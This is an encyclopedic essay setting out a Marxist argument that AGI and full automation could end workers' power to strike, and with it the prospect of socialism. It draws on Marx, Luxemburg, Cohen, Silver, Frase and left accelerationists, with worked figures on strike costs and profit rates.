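# Full Automation and the Loss of Working-Class Leverage: A Marxist Catastrophe Argument

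## Why does Marxist strategy depend on workers' power to stop production?

Marxism is a tradition of social theory and political practice begun by the German writers Karl Marx (1818–1883) and Friedrich Engels (1820–1895). Marxists describe capitalism as a system in which one class owns the factories, land and machines, and lives off part of what a much larger class of workers produces. They want to replace capitalism with common ownership. Their strategy relies on workers' power to stop production by refusing to work, which they have because owners need their labor.

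Some Marxists and other socialists now argue that AI could end that plan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do any economically useful task at least as well as a human, including physical work if combined with robots. Private owners of such systems could reach full automation, where machines can do all the work production needs. Workers would then have nothing to withhold, and capitalism might become impossible to replace. This argument rests on Marx's account of what workers sell and why selling it gives them power over the buyer.

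### Labour-power and surplus value

Marxists define class mainly by ownership rather than income or manners. In a note to the 1888 English edition of the *Communist Manifesto*, Engels defined the bourgeoisie as the owners of the means of production who employ wage labour, and the proletariat as wage labourers who own no means of production and must sell their labour-power to live. A well-paid salaried engineer counts as a worker under this definition. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, uses a similar two-class scheme in which capitalists own and control the capital used in production, and workers are all the employees who do not. Wright concedes that this is unrealistic, since it leaves out the middle class and workers who hold shares, but defends it as a way to isolate how the two classes affect each other.

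Marx distinguished labour-power, the capacity to work, from work itself to explain where profit comes from. A capitalist starts with money, buys commodities, and ends with more money, a sequence Marx wrote as M–C–M′. Cheating could explain one person's gain at another's expense, but in *Capital Volume One* Marx assumes that buyers pay full value for what they get. The increase must then come from using something the capitalist has bought, which Marx identifies as labour-power. Its value, as Cleaver (2005) explains in a study guide to the relevant chapter, is the labour time society needs to produce the worker's means of subsistence, at a standard of living shaped by history. The capitalist uses labour-power by putting the worker to work, and a day's work can add more value than a day's subsistence is worth.

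Suppose a worker in a furniture factory earns $160 for an eight-hour day and adds $40 of new value an hour, or $320 a day, beyond the cost of wood and wear on the machines, which passes into the price of the chairs. After four hours the worker has added as much value as the wage costs the employer. The other four hours are unpaid, and the $160 of value they add is surplus value, which Marx regarded as the source of all profit. He measured exploitation by the ratio of surplus value to wages, here 160/160, or 100%. If the employer extends the day to ten hours at the same wage, the unpaid hours rise to six and the ratio to 150%. Cheaper food and housing can also raise the ratio without a longer day. If the wage falls to $120 because that now buys the same living, the worker covers it in three hours, five hours go unpaid, and the ratio is 167%. A payslip doesn't separate paid from unpaid hours,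 so the wage looks like payment for the whole day.

By the same figures, if 500 such workers strike for a day, they lose $80,000 in wages and the employer loses $80,000 in surplus value, while still owing rent and interest on the idle factory. Each side takes a loss in order to impose one on the other, and the outcome depends largely on who can hold out longer.

Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject this theory of value, but they can still accept the point about strikes. Wright observes that neoclassical economists deny that a competitive market exploits workers, yet treat unions as a kind of monopoly that can force wages above the market rate. Marxists and neoclassical economists both accept that people who jointly control the supply of something necessary can charge for it. Whether machines could create value is a separate dispute.

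### The reserve army

Employers benefit when workers compete with one another for jobs. Marx used the term "reserve army of labour" for the unemployed people whom capital may hire again. Their presence holds wages down, because a worker who demands more knows that an unemployed person would take less. They also give employers a supply of workers to hire when trade picks up. Firms refill the reserve when they install labour-saving machinery to get ahead of their competitors, because the workers they lay off go back to looking for jobs. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) applies this to current AI and describes the threat of displacement as constantly hanging over the people still in work.

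In Marx's account, the unemployed are a reserve that employers may call on again. Their exclusion from production is temporary, and after the next upswing the same people could be workers on strike.

### Structural and associational power

Wright divides workers' power by its source. Associational power comes from collective organisations such as unions, parties, works councils, employee seats on company boards, and sometimes community groups. Unions usually bargain in the labour market, works councils deal with issues inside the firm, and parties act on the state. Structural power results simply from workers' location in the economic system, so a group can have it even if its members have not organised.

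In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver builds on Wright and divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace power when they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a time on something other than wages. A hospital short of anaesthetists, for example, has to pay to keep the ones it has. Workers have workplace power when a small stoppage at their point in production spreads. If companies rely on parts arriving just in time, a railway strike can halt entire corporations, including plants whose own staff are all at work.

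The two kinds of power can move in opposite directions. The assembly line reduced marketplace power because it broke skilled jobs into simple ones that people with little industrial experience could do. Many observers in the early twentieth century expected it to destroy the labour movement. But it also allowed a few well-placed activists to stop a whole plant, as American car workers showed in the 1930s, and a strike at a plant making a key part could idle every plant downstream. Silver adds that in poorer countries that depend on one or two exports, fairly small groups of dockers or railway workers have been able to disrupt the national economy.

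Structural and associational power depend on each other, though not equally. A worker who walks off the line alone will probably lose the job, so workers usually need organisation to win concessions from a strategic position. A union whose members no employer needs can still march, publish and vote, but its strikes cost employers nothing. Silver describes how a decline in workers' power can feed on itself. When labour markets turn against workers, unions win less for their members, who then lose faith in them. The weakened unions are less able to defend the welfare policies that had limited competition for jobs. Silver also cautions that workers' having power does not reliably predict whether they will use it.

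### Capitalism's gravediggers

Any theory of revolution needs a revolutionary subject, a group expected to be both able and motivated to overthrow the existing order. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels gave this role to the working class and argued that capitalism itself was preparing workers for it.

Marx and Engels's account begins with isolated workers who compete with each other and misdirect their anger, smashing machines and burning factories to win back the status of the medieval craftsman. As industry grows, it ruins small traders and artisans, who join the working class, and it brings workers together in large factories. Machinery removes differences of skill and pushes wages towards the same low level, so workers from once separate trades come to have similar interests. They form unions to keep up their pay. Railways connect workers in different towns, and local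 disputes grow into a national, and therefore political, conflict between classes. Marx and Engels thought the lasting gain from most strikes was this growing union, since the victories themselves seldom held. They also thought workers could win reforms along the way, and cited the English law limiting the factory day to ten hours, which workers won by exploiting quarrels among the owners.

The process is dangerous to capitalists because they cannot opt out of it. The *Manifesto* states that "the condition for capital is wage-labour," and wage-labour on the owners' terms depends on workers competing against each other. Every expansion of industry gathers more workers together and so erodes this competition. A capitalist who wants to grow must hire, which helps to assemble the people who will end the system. The *Manifesto* therefore concludes that the bourgeoisie produces "its own grave-diggers".

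Marx and Engels did not think poverty alone qualified anyone for this role. They dismissed peasants, shopkeepers and artisans as conservative because such people fight to keep the small property they have. They were harsher about the very poor outside regular work, the "dangerous class", whom they expected to become hired tools of reaction. The *Manifesto* also argues that the bourgeoisie has become unfit to rule because it lets workers sink so far into pauperism that it has to feed them instead of being fed by them. Marx and Engels took this as a sign that bourgeois rule was ending. Their reasoning assumes that the owners' only source of income is the people they would now be feeding.

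### Cohen's six features

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who came from a Canadian communist family and spent much of his career defending Marx's theory of history, later analyzed this view in his lecture *Equality*, published in 2000. He listed six features that communists had seen in the working class. The last two were supposed to follow from the first four.

| Feature | What communists believed of workers | What it added to the case |
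|---|---|---|
| Majority | They are most of society | Capacity to change society |
| Production | They produce society's wealth | Capacity to change society |
| Exploitation | Owners take part of what they produce | Interest in change, and a claim of justice |
| Need | They are the people in dire need | Interest in change, and a claim on anyone humane |
| Nothing to lose | No outcome of a revolution could leave them worse off | Willingness to take the risk |
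| Revolution | They could and would transform society | The conclusion |

Socialists hardly had to argue for their values while the features seemed to belong to one set of people. A democrat could support the workers as the majority, a humanitarian could support them as the poor, and the workers looked likely to win. Cohen thought the fit had always been loose, and that seeing it as exact took enthusiasm and some self-deception. By the time he wrote, he held, advanced industrial societies still contained key producers, exploited people and needy people, but these were no longer even roughly the same people, and no such group was the great majority. So nobody had both a compelling interest in socialism and a ready capacity to bring it about. Cohen partly blamed technology, which had reduced and divided a class that Marx expected it to enlarge.

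Marxists have answered that nearly everyone in a rich country still sells labour-power for a living, so the proletariat is bigger than ever. Cohen called this, if true, "an entirely boring fact". However the working class is defined, the people in greatest need often have no job, and so no employer to strike against.

A better reply is that the class has moved abroad, and that the features still coincide on a world scale. Cohen accepted that workers in Indian steel mills and Korean electronics factories were exploited and poor. But he denied that they were a majority in their societies, which were then largely agrarian, or that capitalism depended on any particular group of them, since transnational firms could replace one workforce with another. Silver's evidence undermines this last point. She finds that when manufacturers moved to cheaper countries in the 1970s and 1980s, they weakened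 labour in the places they left but created new, strategically placed working classes where they arrived. Brazil, South Africa and South Korea all gained powerful labour movements this way, which raised wages and helped to bring in democracy. Cohen seems to have dismissed the production feature too quickly. His claim that the producers and the needy are no longer the same group still holds up well enough, because a Korean car worker with a strong union is no longer among the world's neediest.

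The separation also matters morally. Cohen quotes the American labour song "Solidarity Forever", in which workers stand "outcast and starving" amid the wonders they have made. The line combines the claim that workers should have what they made with the claim that they need it to survive. These claims can conflict, because if products belong by right to their makers, a starving person who made nothing has no right to them. Cohen concluded that socialists could no longer count on history to supply an agent of change and would have to win people over with moral argument. His diagnosis still left some people able to stop production, even if they were neither poor nor a majority. The argument about AGI goes further because it concerns whether production depends on workers at all.

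### Bargaining, mass strikes and reform

Socialists have disagreed bitterly about how to use workers' power. The most modest use is the ordinary strike, in which union members stop work to win higher pay or shorter hours. The two sides settle once the stoppage costs more than the gap between their positions. Such a strike does not threaten private ownership, because the bargain is worth nothing unless the employer stays in business.

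Rosa Luxemburg (1871–1919), a Polish-born Marxist active in the German Social Democratic Party, thought strikes could lead much further. She drew on the Russian revolution of 1905, which followed several years of mass strikes and unrest. *Spontaneity, strikes and socialism* recounts that the uprising also made the soviet, or workers' council, a central form of working-class organisation. Luxemburg smuggled herself into Russian Poland that December, was imprisoned there, and after her release wrote the pamphlet known in English as *The Mass Strike*. Her party was nervous about the idea. During the debate at its Jena congress, the party's co-founder August Bebel joked that he kept glancing at his boots to see whether they were already wading in blood.

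Luxemburg used "mass strike" to mean a long wave of stoppages, some over wages and some over political rights, each setting off others, rather than a general strike that leaders call for a set date. Smyth's *Spontaneity in Rosa Luxemburg (1871–1919)* stresses that her term is broader than any coordinated withdrawal of labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rosa Luxemburg*, in her view a dispute that starts over hours or pay raises the question of who holds political power, and political struggle in turn prepares the ground for new economic demands. Through these struggles people learn to organise and govern themselves. She thought a party could educate people for such a movement and try to give it direction, but no party committee could start one by order.

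Critics have doubted that stopping production is enough. The historian Geoff Eley thought Luxemburg naive about how far an expanding wave of strikes would democratise society. The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, whose argument Daniel Egan discusses, made the deeper objection that a ruling class also governs through intellectual and moral leadership, by shaping what most people take to be common sense. If Gramsci was right, workers could shut every factory in a country and still lack the support to run the country afterwards. Leverage over production would then be insufficient for a revolution, but it could still be necessary, because in Gramsci's account workers still had to displace a class that controlled the means of production.

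Luxemburg's other great opponent was Eduard Bernstein, Engels's friend and literary executor. In the late 1890s Bernstein argued that capitalism was adapting instead of collapsing, because credit and cartels were steadying it, the middle classes were growing, and more people could vote. He concluded that socialists should give up on revolution and improve workers' lives through unions, cooperatives and parliament. Luxemburg replied that she did not oppose reforms, which trained workers for power. But she thought that anyone who chose legal reform instead of taking power was pursuing a milder capitalism rather than following a calmer road to socialism.

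Reformers have also relied on workers' place in production, although Bernstein's route seems not to need the strike, since votes count the same whether or not the voter has a job. Wright quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who says that in a class compromise workers must accept profit and act in ways that make it possible, while capitalists must commit to turning some of it into higher wages and investment. Workers can offer that restraint only if they are able to act otherwise. Wright himself argues that capitalists may even gain from a strong labour movement. As workers' organisations grow, they at first harm capitalists' interests, because managers can no longer decide everything alone. Past some threshold, they can begin to help capitalists, for instance by supporting training schemes and winning workers' cooperation with new technology. This benefit also depends on the firm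 needing its workers' skill and goodwill.

States have had their own reasons to bargain with workers. Silver argues that from the late nineteenth century, as rival empires armed, governments depended on workers in the factories and at the front, and extended their rights to keep them loyal. *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) fits an economic model to decades of data from the United States after 1945. It finds that worker power rose until the mid-1970s and then fell, and that this was probably the main structural change behind shifts in profitability, unemployment and labour's share of income. Support for unions, minimum wages and high top tax rates rose and fell along with what Jacobo calls the "Communist threat", the fear that workers might replace capitalism altogether. This is an association in one country's history and does not prove that fear caused the reforms. But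 it fits Luxemburg's suspicion that reforms depend on a force outside parliament, and gives some reason to doubt that voting alone could protect them.

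## How would full automation remove that power?

A strike works because the owner loses money while the factory is stopped and cannot restart it without the strikers. Socialists who worry about AGI think owners could stop needing workers in every industry while still owning the factories. The argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Workers can replace capitalism with common ownership only if they have leverage over the people who own the means of production.
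2. Workers have this leverage because owners depend on their labour.
3. AGI, together with robots, will bring full automation, and owners will then depend on nobody's labour.
4. This will happen while private owners still hold the means of production, including the AI systems.
5. The same owners will control whatever else people could use against them, such as weapons, energy supplies and the means of communication.
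6. Nothing that happens later will make owners depend on workers again.

Conclusion: workers will lose the power to replace capitalism, and the chance of socialism may close for good.

Premises 3 to 6 are empirical predictions, and events could prove any of them wrong. Engineers may never build AGI, or may build machines that cost more than people do. A government could nationalise the AI companies first. Soldiers might side with the unemployed. Premise 1 belongs to Marxist theory, and a follower of Bernstein would reject it. Premise 2 claims that labour is the thing owners cannot do without. This is not true by definition, because leverage means the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs, and people can also withhold votes, rent and military service. Premise 5 deals with those alternatives.

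The argument doesn't require mass unemployment. Under full automation, owners might still employ people because their labor is cheap or because customers like them, but the owners could manage without those workers.

### What a strike would cost

Suppose a strike by all of a firm's workers costs it $40,000 a day. If machines can produce a share *a* of the output at the same cost as the workers, the firm can keep that share running during a strike and lose $40,000 × (1 − *a*) a day. The loss is $20,000 a day if machines can produce half the output, $4,000 if they can produce nine tenths, and nothing at full automation.

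This could happen even if the firm kept all 100 people on the payroll and switched on the machines only when they walked out. If the machines can cover nine tenths of the output, each striker costs the firm $40 a day instead of $400 but still loses a full day's pay. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), which Garrison Lovely adapted from the book *Obsolete*, traces the wish for such machines to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English designer of early computers. Babbage valued machinery partly as a check on the idleness and dishonesty of workers, and employers could use it to replace strikers.

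The formula assumes that the firm can sell one part of its output without the rest, but often it can't. At a port, for example, machines might move every container while ten people must clear each ship to dock. If those ten stop work, the whole port stops, and the loss is again $40,000.

| Share of the work machines can do | Workers needed | Daily loss if machines can carry on alone | Daily loss if every task is indispensable | Indispensable case, loss per striker |
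|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $400 |
| Half | 50 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $800 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| All | 0 | $0 | $0 | No strikers |

A strike also costs the union less per day when fewer workers are involved. If the union has $100,000 in its strike fund and pays each striker $100 a day, it can support 100 people for ten days, during which the port loses $400,000. The same fund can support ten people for 100 days, during which the port loses $4 million.

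When every task is indispensable, each striker's leverage rises tenfold as the workforce shrinks from 100 to ten, then vanishes once a machine can also clear the ships. Workers might therefore win their largest pay rises shortly before losing all their power. A successful strike late in the process would be poor evidence against the argument, though it would show that workers still had time to use their leverage. Many Marxists rest their hopes on bottlenecks like this, but how often they occur in real industries is a practical question. Even where they exist, the ten people still working at the port may bargain only for themselves, and the 90 who lost their jobs would need those ten to strike on their behalf.

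Machines can also weaken workers without taking their jobs, because the cost of a machine caps the wage for the same work. If a machine can do the work of the furniture worker who earns $160 a day for $100, no employer with access to the machine has a reason to pay more than $100. The cap falls further if the machine also works through the night. A machine that costs $120 a day and works three eight-hour shifts sets the cap at $40 a shift, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

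In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, an essay for the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, Villarreal (2023) builds on this competition. Villarreal calls machines that can do any work a human can "artificial universal machines" and guesses that they could appear by 2040. They would need electricity and manufactured parts, while humans need food and housing. The cheaper the machines' inputs are relative to human necessities, the lower wages would fall and the longer people would have to work.

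People could still find jobs by working for less than a machine costs, and *AI and the Class Struggle* (Pompougnac, 2026) argues that low wages already let workers undercut machines. But these jobs would give them little leverage. If a person works for $35 a day and a machine can immediately take over for $40, a strike costs the employer only $5 a day.

A boom would not help workers much either. Their marketplace power normally recovers when trade picks up, because firms run short of people to hire. Firms would not face the same shortage if they could meet extra demand by ordering more machines.

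Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, grants that such work could prevent mass unemployment but thinks people would still be disempowered. If every podcaster, personal chef and craft brewer went on strike, little would happen. A chef to the rich might earn more than a car worker does now but have far less power to cause disruption by striking.

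### A needy majority that produces nothing

When Cohen wrote that the features of the working class no longer all belonged to the same group, some people still produced society's wealth and some were still exploited. After full automation, there might be no group of people with either feature.

If owners did stop hiring, workers would keep only one of their old sources of strength on Cohen's list, their numbers. People without capital would still be the majority, and a larger one than before, since managers and software engineers would join them. Without wages they would probably be needier. But they would no longer produce society's wealth, and nobody would exploit them in Marx's sense, because an owner who employs nobody has no unpaid hours to profit from. If they had no income, they might have nothing to lose and risk a revolt, but if they lived on a state allowance, they could lose that.

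People can achieve a good deal in a democracy by force of numbers. John Q (2011), in *Marxism without revolution*, points out that the dominant class suffered a series of historic defeats in the century before the 1970s, which produced the welfare state without a revolution. He hopes to repeat this by mobilising the roughly 80 per cent of Americans who are losing ground. But his programme includes repealing anti-union laws and making it easier to organise, and those measures would do little for people whom no employer needs.

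People's moral claim to what the economy produces would also change. *Equality* discusses "Brother, Can You Spare a Dime?", a hit song of the 1930s in which a man asks for help because he once built a railroad. People in a fully automated economy could make a similar appeal, since their work and their parents' work had made the machines possible. That argument might be sound, but it wouldn't give them the power to strike, because they can't withdraw work they have already done.

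Employers and governments have beaten workers' movements many times, but the movements have often come back. An employer who breaks a strike still has to hire, and the next workforce can organise. Silver found that manufacturers who moved abroad met new labour movements there, and in Marx's account the next economic upswing put the reserve army of the unemployed back to work. Full automation would prevent this recovery because the unemployed would become an absolute surplus population, meaning people whose labour employers will never need again.

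Jacobin compares the result to a worldwide game of musical chairs, in which people's economic position depends on the wealth they happened to hold when their work stopped being worth paying for. People who owned shares in the right companies then could stay rich and leave the shares to their children, while those who owned nothing could no longer catch up by saving from their wages.

For socialists this could be a catastrophe even if nobody went hungry. Owners might pay everyone a generous income, out of kindness or to keep the peace. The recipients would still be unable to change who owned the machines, and they could not strike to restore their income if later owners halved it.

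Premise 6 is the hardest to support, because it covers an unlimited future. Owners might quarrel and look for popular allies, as they did when English workers won the ten-hour day. Machines might fail in ways that only people could repair. Because of these possibilities, the conclusion is only that the chance of socialism *may* be lost for good. A permanent loss is still a different kind of danger from a lost strike or even a failed revolution, after which workers could rebuild their unions and try again.

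### How far could owners free themselves from labour?

The idea of an economy without workers is older than Marxism. Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, a doctoral thesis on work in the AI industry, quotes the English economist David Ricardo (1772–1823), who reasoned that if machinery did all the work, there would be no demand for labour and only capitalists would be entitled to consume anything. According to Liu, Ricardo took technological unemployment much more seriously than Marx did, but did not believe that workers would or should seize the means of production.

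The fullest Marxist treatment is *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019). Its title comes from Marx, who wrote in 1844 of an inhuman power ruling over everything. He was describing workers who had lost control of what they made and how they made it. *Inhuman Power* presents AI as the culmination of that process, the point at which the market system becomes autonomous.

They expect AI to become part of the "general conditions of production", Marx's term for the technologies and institutions on which all firms in a period rely. Railways and electricity once played this role, and companies that sold AI to every other business would hold a similar position. When the book appeared, AI developers still depended heavily on people, both the millions of users who generate data and the workers who clean and label it. But Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage that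 describes the aim as a level of automation "giving capital unprecedented independence from labour". The book warns that data scientists and data cleaners alike may be helping to eliminate their own jobs.

Steinhoff's thesis describes one way this could happen. To mechanise a job in the past, engineers generally had to find out how workers did it and write that knowledge down as rules or build it into a device. Workers whose skills were hard to capture this way kept some marketplace power. Machine learning finds patterns in data, so nobody has to state the rules. AutoML, a set of techniques for automating the design of machine-learning systems, takes over part of the engineers' work as well. Steinhoff calls this "automation without codification". He based his account partly on interviews with workers and managers in the industry, and he admitted that it was uncertain how widely the method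 would apply. If it applies widely, having skills that nobody has codified will no longer protect workers' marketplace power.

Ricardo imagined that human capitalists would still direct the machines and enjoy the proceeds. *Inhuman Power* also considers an outcome in which capital no longer needs any human beings, not even owners. Firms run by machines would compete with one another and reinvest their profits in better machines, with no one to consume the luxuries. Such an economy would count as capitalist only if AGI could create value, as Kjøsen holds. Workers would lose their leverage in either case, so the strategic argument needs only Ricardo's version. In the more extreme version, the owners would eventually share the workers' position, which would give them their own reason to fear full automation.

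Dyer-Witheford and colleagues do not claim that any of this is certain. They call the present "actually-existing AI-capitalism", a play on "actually-existing socialism", the phrase used for the Soviet bloc, and say that this phase may drag on or collapse as the Soviet system did. In a 2019 interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford says that a crisis of employment may come as a "slow tsunami" rather than a sudden wave. A synopsis on the website of the bookseller Powell's is far less guarded, calling AI on its current path an ultimate weapon for capital and saying that only communist revolution can prevent human obsolescence. If full automation would also destroy the workers' means of making a revolution, they would have to make it before full automation arrived.

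Someone might reply that full automation would merely create a new working class made of machines. If machines did all the work, a machine strike would stop everything, and the machines might have grievances of their own. *Classical Econophysics*, a 2009 book by Marxist and other scholars, tentatively offers the slogan "Robots of the world unite".

Villarreal takes the possibility seriously and expects owners to prevent it. He draws on the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who held that schools, churches and the media teach people to see themselves in ways that keep class society going. Villarreal thinks this would be easier with machines, because their makers choose their initial identity directly. Owners would give industrial machines only as much creativity and self-awareness as their tasks required. They would then have workers who never asked for more than their upkeep and could even watch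 over any remaining human colleagues. This argument relies on premise 4, since private owners would be shaping the machines. It also assumes that such shaping works reliably, a technical question that class analysis cannot settle.

### What might happen to people whom owners no longer need?

Villarreal mainly predicts that work will get worse. Marx expected industrial capitalism to drive workers deeper into poverty, but in the richer countries this largely did not happen. Villarreal argues that this was because factories also brought workers together, and they organised to win shorter days and higher pay. In Villarreal's view, fifty years of free-market policies have left unions and workers' parties too weak to do this again, so competition from universal machines could cause the poverty Marx predicted. Villarreal also worries that cheap general-purpose machines and low-paid people would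 leave firms with little reason to invest in more efficient specialised equipment, and that social relations would therefore stop changing even as science advanced.

In this forecast, most people still work, but for longer hours and less money. Villarreal treats the complete disappearance of workers, "a bourgeoisie without a proletariat", as something the rich might dream of, along with the killing of the surplus population. The dream may never come true, but Villarreal thinks it would give reactionary politics a new goal.

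Villarreal also rejects the AI apocalypse, the idea that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity while pursuing some goal of its own. Villarreal calls this another bourgeois dream, arguing that a machine with one rigid goal would be too inflexible to be very intelligent, and that systems built on human language have goals that people can read and reshape. Villarreal concedes that competition between firms and states might lead people to build dangerous machines. But the argument about leverage does not depend on AI escaping human control, because workers could lose everything even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

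The American socialist writer Peter Frase goes further in describing what the owners might want. In his 2011 essay *Four Futures*, which he later expanded into a book, he assumes that the economy no longer needs human labour and asks what else would shape society. He combines two factors, whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether people live as equals or under a hierarchy.

| | Abundant resources | Scarce resources |
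|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism | Socialism |
| Hierarchy | Rentism | Exterminism |

Under rentism, machines could make almost anything at very little cost, but owners of patents and copyrights would charge for permission to make it. Few people could earn the money to pay them. Governments might have to tax profits and hand the money out so that people could pay the fees, though each owner would prefer that the others pay the tax. Frase suggests that the rich might also hire large numbers of servants, purely for status. He thinks such a society could last only while most people accepted its hierarchy as legitimate.

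Exterminism is the future in which there is not enough for everyone to live like the rich. Under capitalism, Frase writes, owners and workers are enemies who need each other. He quotes the workers' boast in "Solidarity Forever" that without their "brain and muscle not a single wheel can turn", and observes that robots would make it false. The rich would then face a large, poor population that they did not need and that might one day seize their property.

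The ruling class could buy people off with welfare payments, but Frase expects this to encourage further demands, as he thinks it did at the height of the welfare state. They could retreat to guarded enclaves and private islands, and live in fear that the defences would fail. Or they could remove the danger by killing the poor. Szetela quotes a line from the book saying that the poor have become "merely a danger and an inconvenience" to a ruling class that no longer lives off their labour.

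Frase calls the four futures ideal types, simplified pictures like Marx's model of a purely capitalist economy, and does not say how likely any of them is. Exterminism requires scarcity, full automation, hierarchy, and owners willing to commit mass murder. The more the machines produce, the less it would cost owners to keep everyone alive. The strategic argument therefore shouldn't rest on exterminism, and it needs only the weaker claim that people without leverage would depend on the owners' restraint. Frase's enclaves matter for premise 5 because a wealthy minority behind walls still depends on human guards, who could refuse orders. He notes that surveillance drones could replace the guards too.

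### Should socialists want full automation?

Left accelerationists, by contrast, welcome the end of work. They want to speed up the technological development that capitalism has begun and turn it to socialist ends. In *Inventing the Future*, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income, and a weaker work ethic (quoted in The Pensive Quill's *Technological utopias nuts and bolts*, 2016). Danaher explains in *Demanding a Post-Work World* (2015) that they want the labour movement to embrace technological unemployment because it would free people from drudgery.

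Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) relies more on economics. According to *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, a review in *Theory, Culture & Society*, Bastani expects technology to end scarcity and create a communist society of "extreme supply". He argues that capitalists profit by selling scarce goods, and can't once machines make those goods almost free.

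These writers have strong grounds for wanting less work, and Marx hoped that machinery would shorten the working day. Their critics complain that they do not say who would bring about this future or how. In *Bruce Robinson reviews Aaron Bastani's 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, Robinson (2019) finds the working class missing from the book as a force that acts and struggles. Robinson also notes that Bastani accepts that today's capitalists are getting around extreme supply by enforcing monopoly rights. That concession damages Bastani's case, because continued enforcement could lead to what Frase calls rentism. Abundance would remove the technical reason for charging people, but owners could still have the legal right to charge them.

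Commune's *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete* objects that the idea of "full automation" ignores how hard it is to win control over technology. After a wave of unofficial strikes during and after the Second World War, employers introduced some of the machinery that accelerationists admire in order to take control of production away from workers. *A Brave New World in the Making* similarly argues that luxury communists abandon a source of democratic power by treating work as mere drudgery. People who work together can make demands together, and it is unclear what would replace this once machines had freed them from work.

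The accelerationists could answer that their demands belong together. A movement that won a basic income and a shorter week while employers still needed workers would face full automation from a position of strength. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the order of events. If full automation came first, people would have to ask for the income after losing their main source of leverage. Even if they won it earlier, they would need some way to defend it. In an interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford makes this point about the popular formula of AI plus basic income, which he thinks would leave people "entirely disempowered" and still dependent on buying what they need from capitalists. Owning the machines in common would offer more protection, because the public would control production as well as receive an income from it.

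Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors describe accelerationism as a "maximising" view of AI, whose supporters accept the industry's promises and assume that socialists can inherit the results. They also criticise a "minimising" view on the left. Its supporters stress how many people still work behind supposedly automatic systems, and regard much talk of automation as a way to frighten workers. Khreiche reports that the three authors agree that such talk is used to intimidate workers, but think the minimising view understates what AI can do. In the interview, Dyer-Witheford concedes that the sceptics were largely right about the technology of 2019, but doubts that they will be right in the long run.

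Both views can lead socialists to neglect the question of who owns AI while workers still have leverage, either because they expect full automation to help them or because they do not expect it to arrive. Dyer-Witheford prefers to start from conflicts already under way, such as disputes over algorithmic management in warehouses and protests by technology workers against military contracts. He does not rule out useful AI under communism, but he leans towards slower growth and less reliance on such systems. Not all of his co-authors agree, and some are interested in a communist form of transhumanism, the project of using technology to change human beings.

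## Could capitalism run without workers?

The argument about leverage assumes that owners could dismiss every worker and still run a capitalist economy. Many Marxists would deny this. If all profit comes from unpaid human labour, an economy without workers has no profit, and full automation would end capitalism. The idea goes back to notes Marx made in 1858.

### The Fragment on Machines

Those notes, now known as the "Fragment on Machines", are part of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx wrote in 1857–58 and never published. Marx argues that as science advances and firms apply it to production, output comes to depend less on how many hours people work and more on the knowledge and machinery they use. The worker stops being the main actor in production and becomes its "watchman and regulator".

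In Marx's theory, capitalism measures wealth in labour time because the labour a product requires determines what it will exchange for. Suppose better machines cut the labour needed to make a load of cloth, including the suppliers' labour, from 1,000 hours to ten. The cloth is as useful as before but has a hundredth of the value. Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing labour time while relying on labour time as its only source of wealth. Eventually, he argues, direct labour will matter so little to what society can produce that "production based on exchange value breaks down".

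Marx expected people to gain from this because they would need to work very little and could use the freed time to develop their abilities. He used the English phrase "general intellect" for the shared knowledge built into machines. Pasquinelli (2019) traces the phrase to the March of Intellect, a British movement for popular education, which *The London Magazine* endorsed in 1828 for the good of the country's "general intellect".

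The Fragment may not represent Marx's settled view. In *Marx against Marx* (2019), Martin Spence calls it an odd work, out of step with the rest of Marx's thought, and finds its treatment of labour and value too narrow. The Fragment also describes only partial automation. People still supervise the machines, and Marx says that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour". These workers can stop the machines, so they still have leverage when the breakdown comes.

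### The falling rate of profit

Marx gave the idea a more exact form in *Capital*. He divided what a capitalist spends into constant capital (*c*), which pays for machines and materials, and variable capital (*v*), which pays wages. Machines and materials only pass their own value on to the product, so the surplus value (*s*) comes entirely from the workers. The rate of profit compares the surplus with everything the capitalist has laid out:

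rate of profit = *s* / (*c* + *v*)

Competition pushes firms to replace workers with machines, which raises spending on machinery and materials (*c*) relative to wages (*v*) and shrinks the only part of the outlay that produces a surplus.

| | *c* | *v* | *s* | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| After firms replace three quarters of the wage bill | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
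| The same few workers, paid almost nothing | 95 | almost 0 | almost 10 | just under 10.5% |
| No living labour | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Exploiting the remaining workers harder could not bring the rate of profit back to 20%. In the second row, those workers add only 10 in new value, 5 for their wages and 5 for the owner. Even if the owner paid no wages and kept all 10, the rate could not exceed 10/95, or about 10.5%. This maximum falls further with each worker who leaves. Longer hours could raise it a little, but the length of the day limits the gain.

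Firms would still have a reason to automate. The first firm to get a new machine can produce more cheaply and sell at the old price, so its profit rises. Its rivals then buy the machine too, the price falls, and every firm ends up with fewer workers producing surplus value. No single firm can prevent this by holding back.

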